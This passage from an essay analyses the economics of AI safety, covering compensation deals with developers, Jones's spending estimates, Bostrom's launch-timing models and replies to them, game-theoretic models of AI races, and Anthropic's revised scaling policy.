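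A deal that leaves nobody worse off isn't necessarily the best deal available. Measure C, in which every firm takes partial precautions, raises the developer's profit to 85 without any payment. Suppose it also reduces expected harm to 28. The two sides together then gain 27 from measure C (5 for the developer and 22 for outsiders) but only 25 from measure D. If outsiders paid 6 for measure C instead of 30 for measure D, both sides would be better off. The developer would make 91 instead of 90, and outsiders would bear 34 in harm and payments instead of 35. But outsiders would face more than five times as much expected harm as the adequate standard allows. Even if the no-sacrifice argument works for AI, it may therefore support a deal that falls well below adequate safety.

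### What people would pay

The figure of 45 is invented, but Jones has estimated how much it would be worth spending to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when assessing safety policies. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). Spread over the ten or twenty years the danger may take to arrive, that is perhaps 5–10% of income a year, and less if the money would remove only part of the risk.

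His model allows for that. It assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, with the danger arriving after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year of gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, about 1.6 years' worth of GDP in total. This removes two-thirds of the removable risk and lowers the overall chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives different answers:

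| Assumption | Best annual spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions and an extinction risk between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. The best share is zero when the risk is very small or when money does little to reduce it, because even the first dollar then buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, it is zero at a risk of 0.1%.

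Except in the last row of the table, these calculations give no weight to future generations. Jones notes that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley similarly conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending on catastrophic risks even if only people alive today count.

For comparison, he notes that the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%. He admits there is little reason to think 4% was the ideal amount, and Gilson (2026) quotes him as saying that he can't tell "exactly what the right" number is for AI either. His results depend heavily on his guess about how much risk a year's GDP would remove, which nobody has tested.

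Even 1% of US GDP would be roughly $290 billion a year. Whether the public could easily compensate developers depends on what their safety measures cost, and OpenAI, for one, has not put a figure on its new security standards.

The estimates also depend on somebody deciding for everyone. A single American who gives up $100,000 barely changes the risk, so she would rather keep her money and let others pay. Taxes can solve this problem within a country, but people everywhere are exposed to the risk and no government can tax them all. The $10 million figure is also specific to Americans. A farmer in Malawi may face the same danger and value his life as highly, but could pay only a tiny fraction of that sum. What people would pay can therefore understate the harm they face, as in Kelleher's example of the vitamin-maker's neighbour.

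### How AI differs from greenhouse gas

The deal is easier to arrange for AI in one respect. Most of the harm from greenhouse gases will fall on people who aren't born yet, so Broome's proposal needs a chain of generations and very long debts to pass payments back to people alive today. If AI causes a catastrophe in the next decade or two, most of its victims will be people who are already alive and could pay for safety through ordinary taxes. The non-identity problem also largely disappears.

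The sums above still leave out everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. They can't pay for their own existence, and Broome's test can't count them as losers. Someone who cares about the long-term future will therefore think the sums are too low.

Charging for the harm is harder. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a government can tax emissions by the tonne. AI risk has no such unit. Jones asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run AI, and spend the money on safety research. Such a tax would be fairly easy to collect, but it would discourage computing rather than carelessness. A careful firm with 100,000 chips would pay ten times as much as a reckless firm with 10,000. Like a carbon tax without compensation, it would also leave developers worse off than under business as usual.

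People also disagree about how large the risk is. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges leading arguments for such estimates and suggests that doubts about them would make work on problems such as poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive.

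A developer and the public can reach a deal even if they disagree about the danger. A developer that thinks its systems are harmless can still accept a payment of 30 for a measure that costs it 20. Disagreement among the public is more of a problem. Suppose ten taxpayers split the payment equally, so each pays 3. Five of them would be willing to pay 9 each for the extra safety, and the other five think the danger is imaginary. The believers each gain 6, while the sceptics, in their own view, each lose 3. Charging only the believers would leave nobody worse off, but it would give believers a reason to claim to be sceptics.

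Even people who agree about the risk can gain only in the way people gain from insurance. An expected harm of 50 might be a 10% chance of losing 500, which measure D cuts to 1%. If outsiders pay 30 for the measure, they expect to come out ahead. But there is a 90% chance that no accident would have happened anyway, and then they are 30 poorer than they would have been. In another 9% of cases the measure saves them 500, and in the remaining 1% they pay and still suffer the accident. So "no sacrifice" has to mean that nobody expects to lose when the parties make the deal, even though some may lose in the end.

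Courts can make a developer compensate the victims of an ordinary accident afterwards, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to claim the money or pay it. For the worst risks, any price or payment therefore has to change the developer's behaviour beforehand.

Another difference is that developers and their families would die too if AI caused human extinction, whereas the owner of an oil field can expect to escape most of the damage from his oil. This should reduce the payment a developer needs. Suppose a firm belongs to its 5,000 staff, and a safety measure that costs them $200 million would reduce everyone's risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, the added safety is worth $10,000 to each of them, or $50 million altogether, so they would need only $150 million to be no worse off.

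But the firm would still give no weight to the other eight billion people the measure protects, and staff who think the risk is negligible would still want the full $200 million. The shared danger also gives developers no reason to prevent harms they don't share, such as scams.

### Bostrom's argument against waiting

The argument so far has treated the money outsiders pay for greater safety as their only loss from it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that they may also lose their lives if safety measures delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths if it goes well. Every option is therefore risky. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering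 a dangerous operation. The operation might kill her at once, but without it she will die soon anyway.

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people alive now have 40 more years to live on average, and that a successful launch would lower everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *p* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it increases life expectancy when

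(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This is true as long as *p* is below about 97%. If success would only raise the number of years people could expect to live from 40 to 60, the limit drops to 33%.

People could also delay the launch while researchers make it safer. Someone with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying each year. In Bostrom's basic model, waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as each further year of work reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than that. Suppose the risk is 20% and halves every year. The first year of work removes 10 percentage points, so waiting is worthwhile. After about 2.6 years, the risk has fallen to between 3% and 4% and further work removes less than 2.5 points a year, so it is time to launch. If the risk had started at 1%, even halving it would not have justified a year's delay.

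| Fall in risk each year | Initial risk 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | launch now | launch now | wait 8.1 months | wait 9.4 years | wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | launch now | wait 6.8 months | wait 2.6 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | launch now | wait 8.2 months | wait 1.3 years | wait 1.7 years | wait 1.9 years |

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest soon after a very capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In his more detailed models, the best time to pause is usually then, before full deployment, and the best pause often lasts a few months or years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doesn't claim that his analysis settles what governments should do, because he considers only the interests of people alive now and leaves those of future generations for later work.

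### When delay costs the public too

The delayed benefits in Bostrom's argument can rule out a deal. Measure D saves outsiders 45 in expected harm. If it also delays benefits worth 15 to them, their gain falls to 30, and only a payment to the developer of between 20 and 30 leaves both sides no worse off. If the delayed benefits are worth 30, outsiders gain only 15. That is less than the 20 the developer needs, so no payment between them makes measure D a Pareto improvement on business as usual.

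Part of this cost may already appear in the developer's accounts. Suppose a delayed drug would have been worth 15 to patients, who would have paid the developer 5 for it. The delay costs the patients a net 10 and the developer 5 in revenue. An analyst who counts 15 for the patients and another 5 for the developer counts the payment twice.

Only measures that delay something useful cause this harm. A classifier that adds 1% to the cost of running a model doesn't delay a cure. Even a pause may cause fewer deaths than occur during it. About 2.4 million people die in any two weeks, but a two-week pause causes only the deaths that an earlier launch would have prevented. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, partly because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials.

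Delay also affects people differently. Bostrom points out that old, ill or poor people generally have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch than young, comfortable people. An 85-year-old might prefer to launch at a 20% risk, while her granddaughter would rather wait ten years. Either policy would leave one of them worse off, in her own view, than the other policy would. Money might make up the difference in some cases, but it is of little use to a dying woman whose only hope was a treatment that an earlier launch might have brought. The dead are hard to compensate, whether they died while waiting or were killed by AI.

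Delay can also prolong the danger from AI that already exists. In Gan's model, an extra month of safety research makes all later development safer, but the hazard from the developer's present capabilities continues during that month. The month is worthwhile only if it reduces later risk by more than the risk it adds.

Finally, a developer can lose a lot from a badly designed pause while the public gains little. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. A pause might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. Work might move to secret military projects or less scrupulous countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. If, for reasons like these, measure D reduced expected harm only from 50 to 35, the public's gain of 15 would again be less than the developer's loss of 20.

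### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom's models measure what people want in quality-adjusted years of life, and most of his critics reject that measure. In the online discussion of his paper, Jan Kulveit objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children is a reason to wait, while concern for elderly parents is a reason to hurry. He accepted that the wish for humanity to survive needs a separate analysis.

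Another critic, Oliver Habryka, thinks that ignoring future people decides the question in advance. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, he says, they would have gambled everything on the faintest chance of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. He argues that societies do care about their descendants, citing nuclear waste rules that cover risks centuries ahead. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on future generations than on people alive now. He regards the interests of existing people as one part of a larger moral view, and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies.

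The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He expects that most people would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree may be too much, since it would amount to a ban on superintelligence, but he thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

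This objection matters for the no-sacrifice argument because Broome's test depends on people's preferences, not on how long they can expect to live. Someone who gains expected years from a launch but would rather not take the risk is worse off by that test. A Pareto improvement allows no losers, so it is a stricter requirement than Häggström's majority. Bostrom's calculation could therefore be correct without showing that an early launch involves no sacrifice.

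His use of averages creates a similar problem. A footnote in the paper allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simple model would favour a launch that was certain to kill 96 of every 100 people if the other four could expect to live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56.

Bostrom's model may also leave out some possible outcomes. One reader suggested that a failed launch could leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, which might be worse than death. If so, people should accept less risk than the model implies, even if they care only about themselves.

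Life without superintelligence could also be better than he assumes. His simple model compares a launch with a world in which people keep dying at today's rate, but medicine may improve. He agrees that this would make a longer wait reasonable. In one of his scenarios, with an initial risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If other advances had already reduced death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 for people who care more about the distant future.

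The same issue arises in economic models. In an earlier paper, Jones found that fairly large risks from AI could be worth taking if AI reduced mortality. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extends that model to allow for economic growth without advanced AI, and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks. How much people lose by waiting for advanced AI therefore depends on what they can expect in the meantime.

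## What is business as usual when developers are racing?

In the invented example, the developer makes 100 now but expects only 80 if it takes no new precautions. Its rivals are releasing better models, so it has to cut its prices and spend more on chips to keep its customers, which forces its rivals to do the same. The competitive trajectory is the course that developers' speed, spending and safety would take if each kept responding to its rivals. When developers are racing, business as usual is a forecast of this trajectory, so it can be much worse than the present.

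Business as usual can also keep getting worse. Suppose the developer would make a profit of 80 next year and 70 the year after without a precaution, but 75 in both years with it. The precaution is then a loss of 5 in the first year and a gain of 5 in the second.

Danger can grow along the trajectory as well. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs racing from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months, and Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the progress, which takes about the last three months. After 15 months without a disaster, a lab in this model would still have most of the danger ahead of it.

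### Two firms, four outcomes

Suppose the developer has one identical rival. Each firm can either race or take the partial precautions from the invented example.

| | Rival races | Rival takes precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer races | 80 each | Developer 95, rival 65 |
| Developer takes precautions | Developer 65, rival 95 | 85 each |

If the rival races, the developer makes 80 by racing and 65 by being careful. If the rival is careful, the developer makes 95 by racing and 85 by being careful. The developer makes more by racing in both cases. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and make 80, although both would make 85 if they were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

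The same precautions therefore have three effects on the developer's profit. They cost it 15 if its rival keeps racing. They cost it 10 if its rival is already careful, because it gives up the 95 it could have made by racing alone. If both firms adopt them together, each gains 5, because the developer's own precautions still reduce its profit by 15 but its rival's add 20.

This makes it easy to overestimate the cost of a rule that applies to everyone. Here, the rule would raise the two firms' combined profit from 160 to 170. But if a regulator asks each firm what the precautions would cost it, both can honestly answer 15, because each assumes that the other will race. The regulator might add these figures and conclude that the rule would cost the industry 30.

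Joint precautions that raise profits aren't necessarily good for everyone else. The extra 5 might come from customers who trust the industry more, or from customers who pay more because the firms compete less. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that when the heads of several AI companies supported slower development in September 2026, critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established firms.

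The two firms could promise each other to be careful, but each could then make another 10 by breaking the promise. If they face the same choice every year, the prospect of retaliation might stop them. Suppose each firm is careful until the other breaks the promise, and then races forever. A firm that breaks it gains 10 in the first year and loses 5 in every year after that. The firm does better by keeping the promise if it values a dollar of next year's profit at 67 cents or more today. If it could hide the breach for a year, it would gain 10 twice before its rival retaliated, and this threshold would rise to about 82 cents.

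### What makes labs race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of an AI race in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises it. In the model, each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. The team with the highest score wins, and safety lowers a team's score. A disaster leaves every team with nothing. A team that cuts its safety is more likely to win, which gives the other teams a reason to cut theirs.

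How much risk the teams take depends partly on their enmity, meaning how bad each thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. A team that thinks they would be equally bad has nothing to lose by taking risks to get ahead. It also depends on what share of its score a team has to give up for safety. If full safety takes away one point, a team with seven points can give that up and still beat a team with five, but a team with half a point cannot. The teams choose only once, so none can respond to what a rival does.

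Gan separates the incentive to race into three parts. He asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab would accept it, and calls this amount the lab's hurdle. A lab with a high hurdle turns down delays that would make everyone a good deal safer. For a racing lab,

hurdle = r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize, and κ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning it.

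The first term is discounting, because money is worth more the sooner it comes. The second is an externality. A catastrophe caused by one lab's AI would destroy the business of all three, but each lab counts only its own loss. The third is the contest for the prize. With Gan's numbers, the three terms are 0.25%, 0.50% and 7.5% a month, or about 8.3% in total. If the labs set a common speed to maximise their joint value, only the discounting would remain, and they would accept any month of delay that reduced the danger by at least 0.25%.

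| | Hurdle, % a month | Compute spent on making AI more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Labs race, without the externality | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Labs race, without the contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| One speed for all labs | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

At the common speed, the labs take 69 months to cover what takes 18 months in the race.

The contest looks like the main cause, but Gan didn't measure its effect. He assumed that racing labs would spend half of their compute on capability research, found that discounting and the externality could explain very little of that, and set κ high enough to explain the rest. The contest and the externality also strengthen each other, so the contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common speed depends on which he removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, but the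 contest accounts for only 39% if he removes the externality first. The average is 65%, or 44% if a full-speed race has a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative.

Gan's model has the same pattern as the two-firm game. When one lab adopts the slow common speed alone, its rivals reduce their research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Suppose a lab is worth 100 if it survives without winning the prize, and the prize is worth 300, which is the ratio Gan uses. After discounting and allowing for the chance of catastrophe, a lab's expected value is about 48 if all the labs race, about 160 if all adopt the slow speed, and about 38 if it slows down alone. The lab that slows down alone is more likely to survive, but its chance of the prize drops from a third to about 1%, and its rivals' expected value rises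 to about 100 each. (Gan doesn't make this calculation.) So the same restraint lowers a lab's expected value by about a fifth if it acts alone, and more than triples it if all the labs act together.

Safety measures also change the trajectory. In the model, labs normally spend 5% of their compute on safety. If a rule made all of them spend 25%, they would feel safer and race faster, putting 75% of their compute into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, but only from 75% to 54%. An estimate that held the labs' speed constant would overstate the rule's benefit.

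### Whether a shared disaster deters anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a disaster, however severe, does not make firms hold back if the disaster would hurt all of them equally.

For example, suppose two firms are racing to deploy a very powerful AI. The first to deploy gains 100 and the other gains nothing. Whichever firm deploys it, there is a 30% chance that the AI causes a disaster in which each firm would lose 500, so each has an expected loss of 150. The winner can therefore expect −50 and the loser −150. Winning is better by 100, and this would still be true if each firm stood to lose 5,000, because the expected loss is the same for the winner and the loser.

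Both firms would be better off if neither deployed. But a firm that is sure its rival will deploy gains nothing by waiting, because it faces the same disaster and also loses the prize. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which firms deploy even though they expect a loss. This region grows as the disaster gets worse. In the example, firms race at a loss for any prize below 150. If the expected loss from a disaster were 300, they would do so for any prize below 300.

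Tan's conclusion depends on what a firm expects to happen if it waits, because even a large disaster deters a firm only if it believes that its own restraint could help prevent it. He assumes that the race is already under way, that the rival will go ahead, and that the winner takes almost everything. He contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which two players decide whether to race at all. In that model, restraint can be stable if the expected harm is greater than the advantage of being first. Restraint can also be stable in the example. A firm that trusts its rival to wait gets 0 by waiting and −50 by deploying, so it waits.

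Tan suggests two ways to change the incentives. The first is to make a firm liable for the harm it causes. In his two-player model, the liability has to be twice the loss one player would suffer in the disaster, because both players suffer it. The second is to make the winner share the prize. If the two firms in the example had to split the 100 equally, neither would gain anything by being first. He doubts that smaller accidents would slow the race, because the prize would stay the same size.

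Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion by letting firms watch each other and change speed at any time. In their model, safety improves at a steady rate. As long as the more advanced firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle, there is no danger. Beyond that, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for ever, and the further ahead of safety the leader gets, the greater the risk can be. If both firms race, both become more profitable, so slowing down has a real cost even when they do it together. Starting level with each other and with safety, they do at least as well by keeping pace with safety as by racing if

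risk ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

where α − β is the rate at which each firm's profit grows if both race, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The risk is an average figure for the whole race. Suppose profits grow by 4% a year in a race, and safety advances at half of top speed. Keeping pace with safety means giving up 2 percentage points of growth a year, so it pays if racing has a risk of disaster of at least 2% a year.

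Both firms may keep racing even if they would do better by slowing down. The economists find that when the risk is low, the firms can only be expected to race. When it is high, each firm has enough reason to slow down, and racing is no longer stable. In between, racing and slowing down are both stable, because each firm does what it expects the other to do.

In the middle case, business as usual could mean either that the firms race or that they keep pace with safety. A law that makes them keep pace benefits both firms if they would otherwise race, but makes no difference to them if they would have kept pace anyway. A forecaster couldn't use better data on the technology to determine which baseline applies, because that depends on what the firms expect of each other.

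Secrecy makes slowing down harder. If a firm can develop a better model internally and reveal it only later, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain by cheating. Faster safety research helps, but even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, both firms still race under some conditions.

Two months earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) had studied firms that can't restart once they stop. The paper begins with a meeting in January 2026 at which Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In the model, once the risk is high enough, each firm likewise wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

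If firms can see at once when a rival stops, they stop no later than a firm would if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. Such a firm mistakenly uses the present position as its baseline. It overestimates what it can gain by continuing because it ignores the progress its rival will make in the meantime.

If news of a stop travels slowly enough, a race that never ends can also be stable, and disaster is then certain. When each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, both can race to disaster even though both would have been willing to stop. Better monitoring can make things worse at first, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

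### People and language models in a race

All of these models assume that firms calculate what is best for them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338. Each person played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps.

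In each round, the two players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the one who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, or they split the prize if they were level. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen it, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

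In a single round, two unsafe players did better than two safe ones, the reverse of the two-firm game. Over the whole race, the risk of losing everything could change this. In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60%. Even at 60%, the temptation to choose Unsafe was strong, because a player who did so just once against someone who always chose Safe could win the whole prize, with an expected score of about 103 points.

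The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. After the first round, people chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, people chose it 64% of the time.

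The researchers then looked for patterns they hadn't planned to test. The clearest was that people responded to their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 80% higher after a round in which only the rival had chosen Unsafe than after a comparable round in which both had chosen Safe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each further step ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. But this result was only just statistically significant, and it wasn't significant when players' first choices were excluded. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

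The experiment is also weak evidence of how firms would behave. Participants played for a few pounds and risked only their own winnings, whereas a developer can endanger its rivals and the public. Every participant had a competitor, so the experiment couldn't measure how much more careful people would have been without one. A company also has investors and lawyers, can take months to decide, and may care about its reputation.

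Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same kind of race using seven AI language models, with two to five players. The models didn't share a strategy. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the state of the race, and its choices could change when the researchers presented the same game differently. If a player doesn't know who is ahead, its choices are weak evidence of how it responds to falling behind, and even weaker evidence of how a company would.

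### Would the leader gain from slowing down?

In the two-firm game, joint precautions help both firms equally because the firms are alike. A developer that expects to win the race might have more to lose from such precautions. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, claims that even this developer would be better off if everyone held back. He gives three reasons. A catastrophe would harm the winner as well as the losers. Nobody can be sure of winning, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in early 2025 when it caught up with the leading models at a much lower cost. And a lead may not last, because others can copy, steal or rediscover the technology.

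Whether he is right depends on how large the risk is and how much of its lead the leader would keep if both firms slowed down. Suppose the winner gets 200 and the loser nothing, and the leader has a 90% chance of winning a race that doesn't end in catastrophe. If there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both firms with nothing, the leader's expected payoff from racing is 162. If both firms slow down, there is no risk of catastrophe, but the other firm has time to catch up. The leader's chance of winning falls to 60%, and its expected payoff is 120. The leader therefore prefers to race unless the chance of catastrophe is more than one in three.

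| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Leader, if both race | Leader, if both slow down | Other firm, if both race | Other firm, if both slow down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 162 | 120 | 18 | 80 |
| 33% | 120 | 120 | 13 | 80 |
| 50% | 90 | 120 | 10 | 80 |

Dasdan assumes that firms would keep their relative positions if they all slowed down. If the leader's chance of winning stayed at 90%, its expected payoff from slowing down would be 180. Ignoring any loss from the delay, it would gain by slowing down to avoid even a small risk. But a lead is hard to preserve. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the leader waits for its rival or for safety to catch up, while the rival keeps racing.

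His second reason is also weaker for a developer with a large lead. If two firms are level, each has a 50% chance of winning and neither knows which of them would benefit from a race, but a firm with a 90% chance has a good idea which one would. His third reason is stronger, because a lead that won't last is worth less, so a firm has less reason to take risks to win it.

Dasdan accepts that his argument depends on two factual claims: that the risk is large enough to outweigh the prize, and that developers take it into account. He thinks the second is weaker. He adds that even developers who ignore the risk would lose by racing, because they duplicate one another's research, bid up salaries and buy expensive equipment that may soon be obsolete. This may be true, but not of every race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where development has no direct cost, two firms that face little risk earn more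 by racing than by slowing down together.

So joint restraint isn't always better for everybody. In the example, a payment between the firms could make it better for both, because a race destroys value that they could share. At a 10% risk, slowing down leaves the leader 42 worse off and the other firm 62 better off. If the other firm paid the leader 50, both would be better off than if they had raced. Broome proposes the same combination of restraint and compensation for greenhouse gas, but in this case both sides of the bargain are causing the danger.

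### The trajectory a developer helps to create

When one spectator at a football match stands up to see better, the people behind have to stand too. Soon everyone is standing, and nobody sees any better than before. Anyone who then sits down alone can't see the match. That is a real loss, but the person who stood up first has little basis for complaining about it.

Developers are in a similar situation. When a developer says that precautions would cost it 15, it is treating its rival's racing as something it can't influence. But the rival is racing partly because of the developer, and can say the same. Each is right about its own costs if it acts alone, but both affect the trajectory. Even with three labs in Gan's model, one lab that slows down reduces the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points while its rivals keep racing.

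A developer can also make its own precautions more expensive. Suppose it starts releasing models before it has finished testing them, and its rival responds by doing the same. Both firms now spend more to stay level, so each makes 70 instead of 80. If the developer alone went back to finishing its tests first, it would make 45, so precautions that used to cost it 15 would now cost 25. Anyone predicting what the developer will do should use 25. But it would be odd to excuse the developer from taking precautions because of a cost it helped to raise.

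The company that set the pace is more responsible for the race than a small company that entered the market after it began. The small company may have to match its competitors' speed or shut down, and it could do little to change their speed.

A rival's response can also make precautions cheaper than they look. If the developer's example persuades its rival to be careful too, the developer makes 85 instead of 65. It comes out ahead on average if the chance of this is above 75%. A developer that reports a cost of 15 is assuming that the chance is zero.

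The remaining question is whether a developer can claim a loss when it gives up an advantage it would have only if others held back. In the two-firm game, a firm has this advantage when it races while its rival is careful, which makes it 95. With joint precautions, it makes 10 less than that.

Suppose the rival has said that it will be careful only if the developer is. Then the developer can't make 95 by racing, because its rival would race too. Its business-as-usual forecast is 80, so joint precautions, which would bring it 85, are a gain of 5. They are a loss of 10 only when compared with 95, which nobody expects it to make.

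But if the rival would be careful anyway, perhaps because its owners insist on it or the law in its country requires it, the developer can expect to make 95 by racing. It really would lose 10 by taking the same precautions.

But the developer would have a weak claim to compensation for losing its extra 10. A man who jumps a queue saves ten minutes only because everyone else waits their turn. If someone sends him to the back, he can't reasonably ask the people in front of him to compensate him for the lost time. The developer's extra 10 likewise depends on its rival being careful, and the rival already loses out because of the racing. It makes 65 while the developer races, and would make 85 if the developer were careful too.

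## Which baselines do developers' policies and the law use?

Several AI developers publish safety policies, which list the dangers they test their models for and what they will do if they find them. The policies are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. A developer might promise to keep the danger from its models below a fixed level whatever anyone else does, or it might promise only to avoid adding much to the danger that already exists. If a rival's carelessness raises the existing danger, a developer that made the second promise can do less and still keep it, but the fixed level is as hard to meet as before.

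### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's early policies set a fixed baseline. Once a model passed a threshold of dangerous ability, the company could deploy it only with the required safeguards. Anthropic gave up this promise in February 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the total danger from AI depends on several developers. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

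Anthropic also had political reasons for revising its safety policy. It had hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies and that these would become industry standards or shape the law. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes the company as saying that only parts of this plan had worked. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* quotes the company's complaint that governments now put competitiveness and growth first.

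Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. The industry list in effect describes what Anthropic considers adequate, but the company says it cannot commit to following the list alone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi infers that if the list describes what safety requires, anything less is not enough.

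Anthropic still promises to delay its work in some situations, depending on who else has a "highly capable" model. Roughly, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or help double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
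| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To be at least as safe as those competitors, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor has such a model and can't show that it is safe | No promise to delay |

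Anthropic doesn't list the last situation, but it follows from the other three. Anthropic holds itself to adequate safety when it is well ahead, but once a single careless competitor is level with it, the baseline becomes the race as it stands, even if all the others are careful.

Anthropic has withdrawn a promise to stop developing dangerous models, but it hasn't promised to continue. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) notes that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. City AM therefore slightly overstated the change when it reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Still, the policy doesn't require Anthropic to pause in that case, and thezvi calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

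### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger that a model adds to what would exist without it. It makes sense to consider marginal risk because if a chatbot refuses to repeat a fact from a school chemistry book, nobody is much safer, since anyone who wants the fact can look it up. An absolute standard is based on the total danger, including danger that the developer didn't add.

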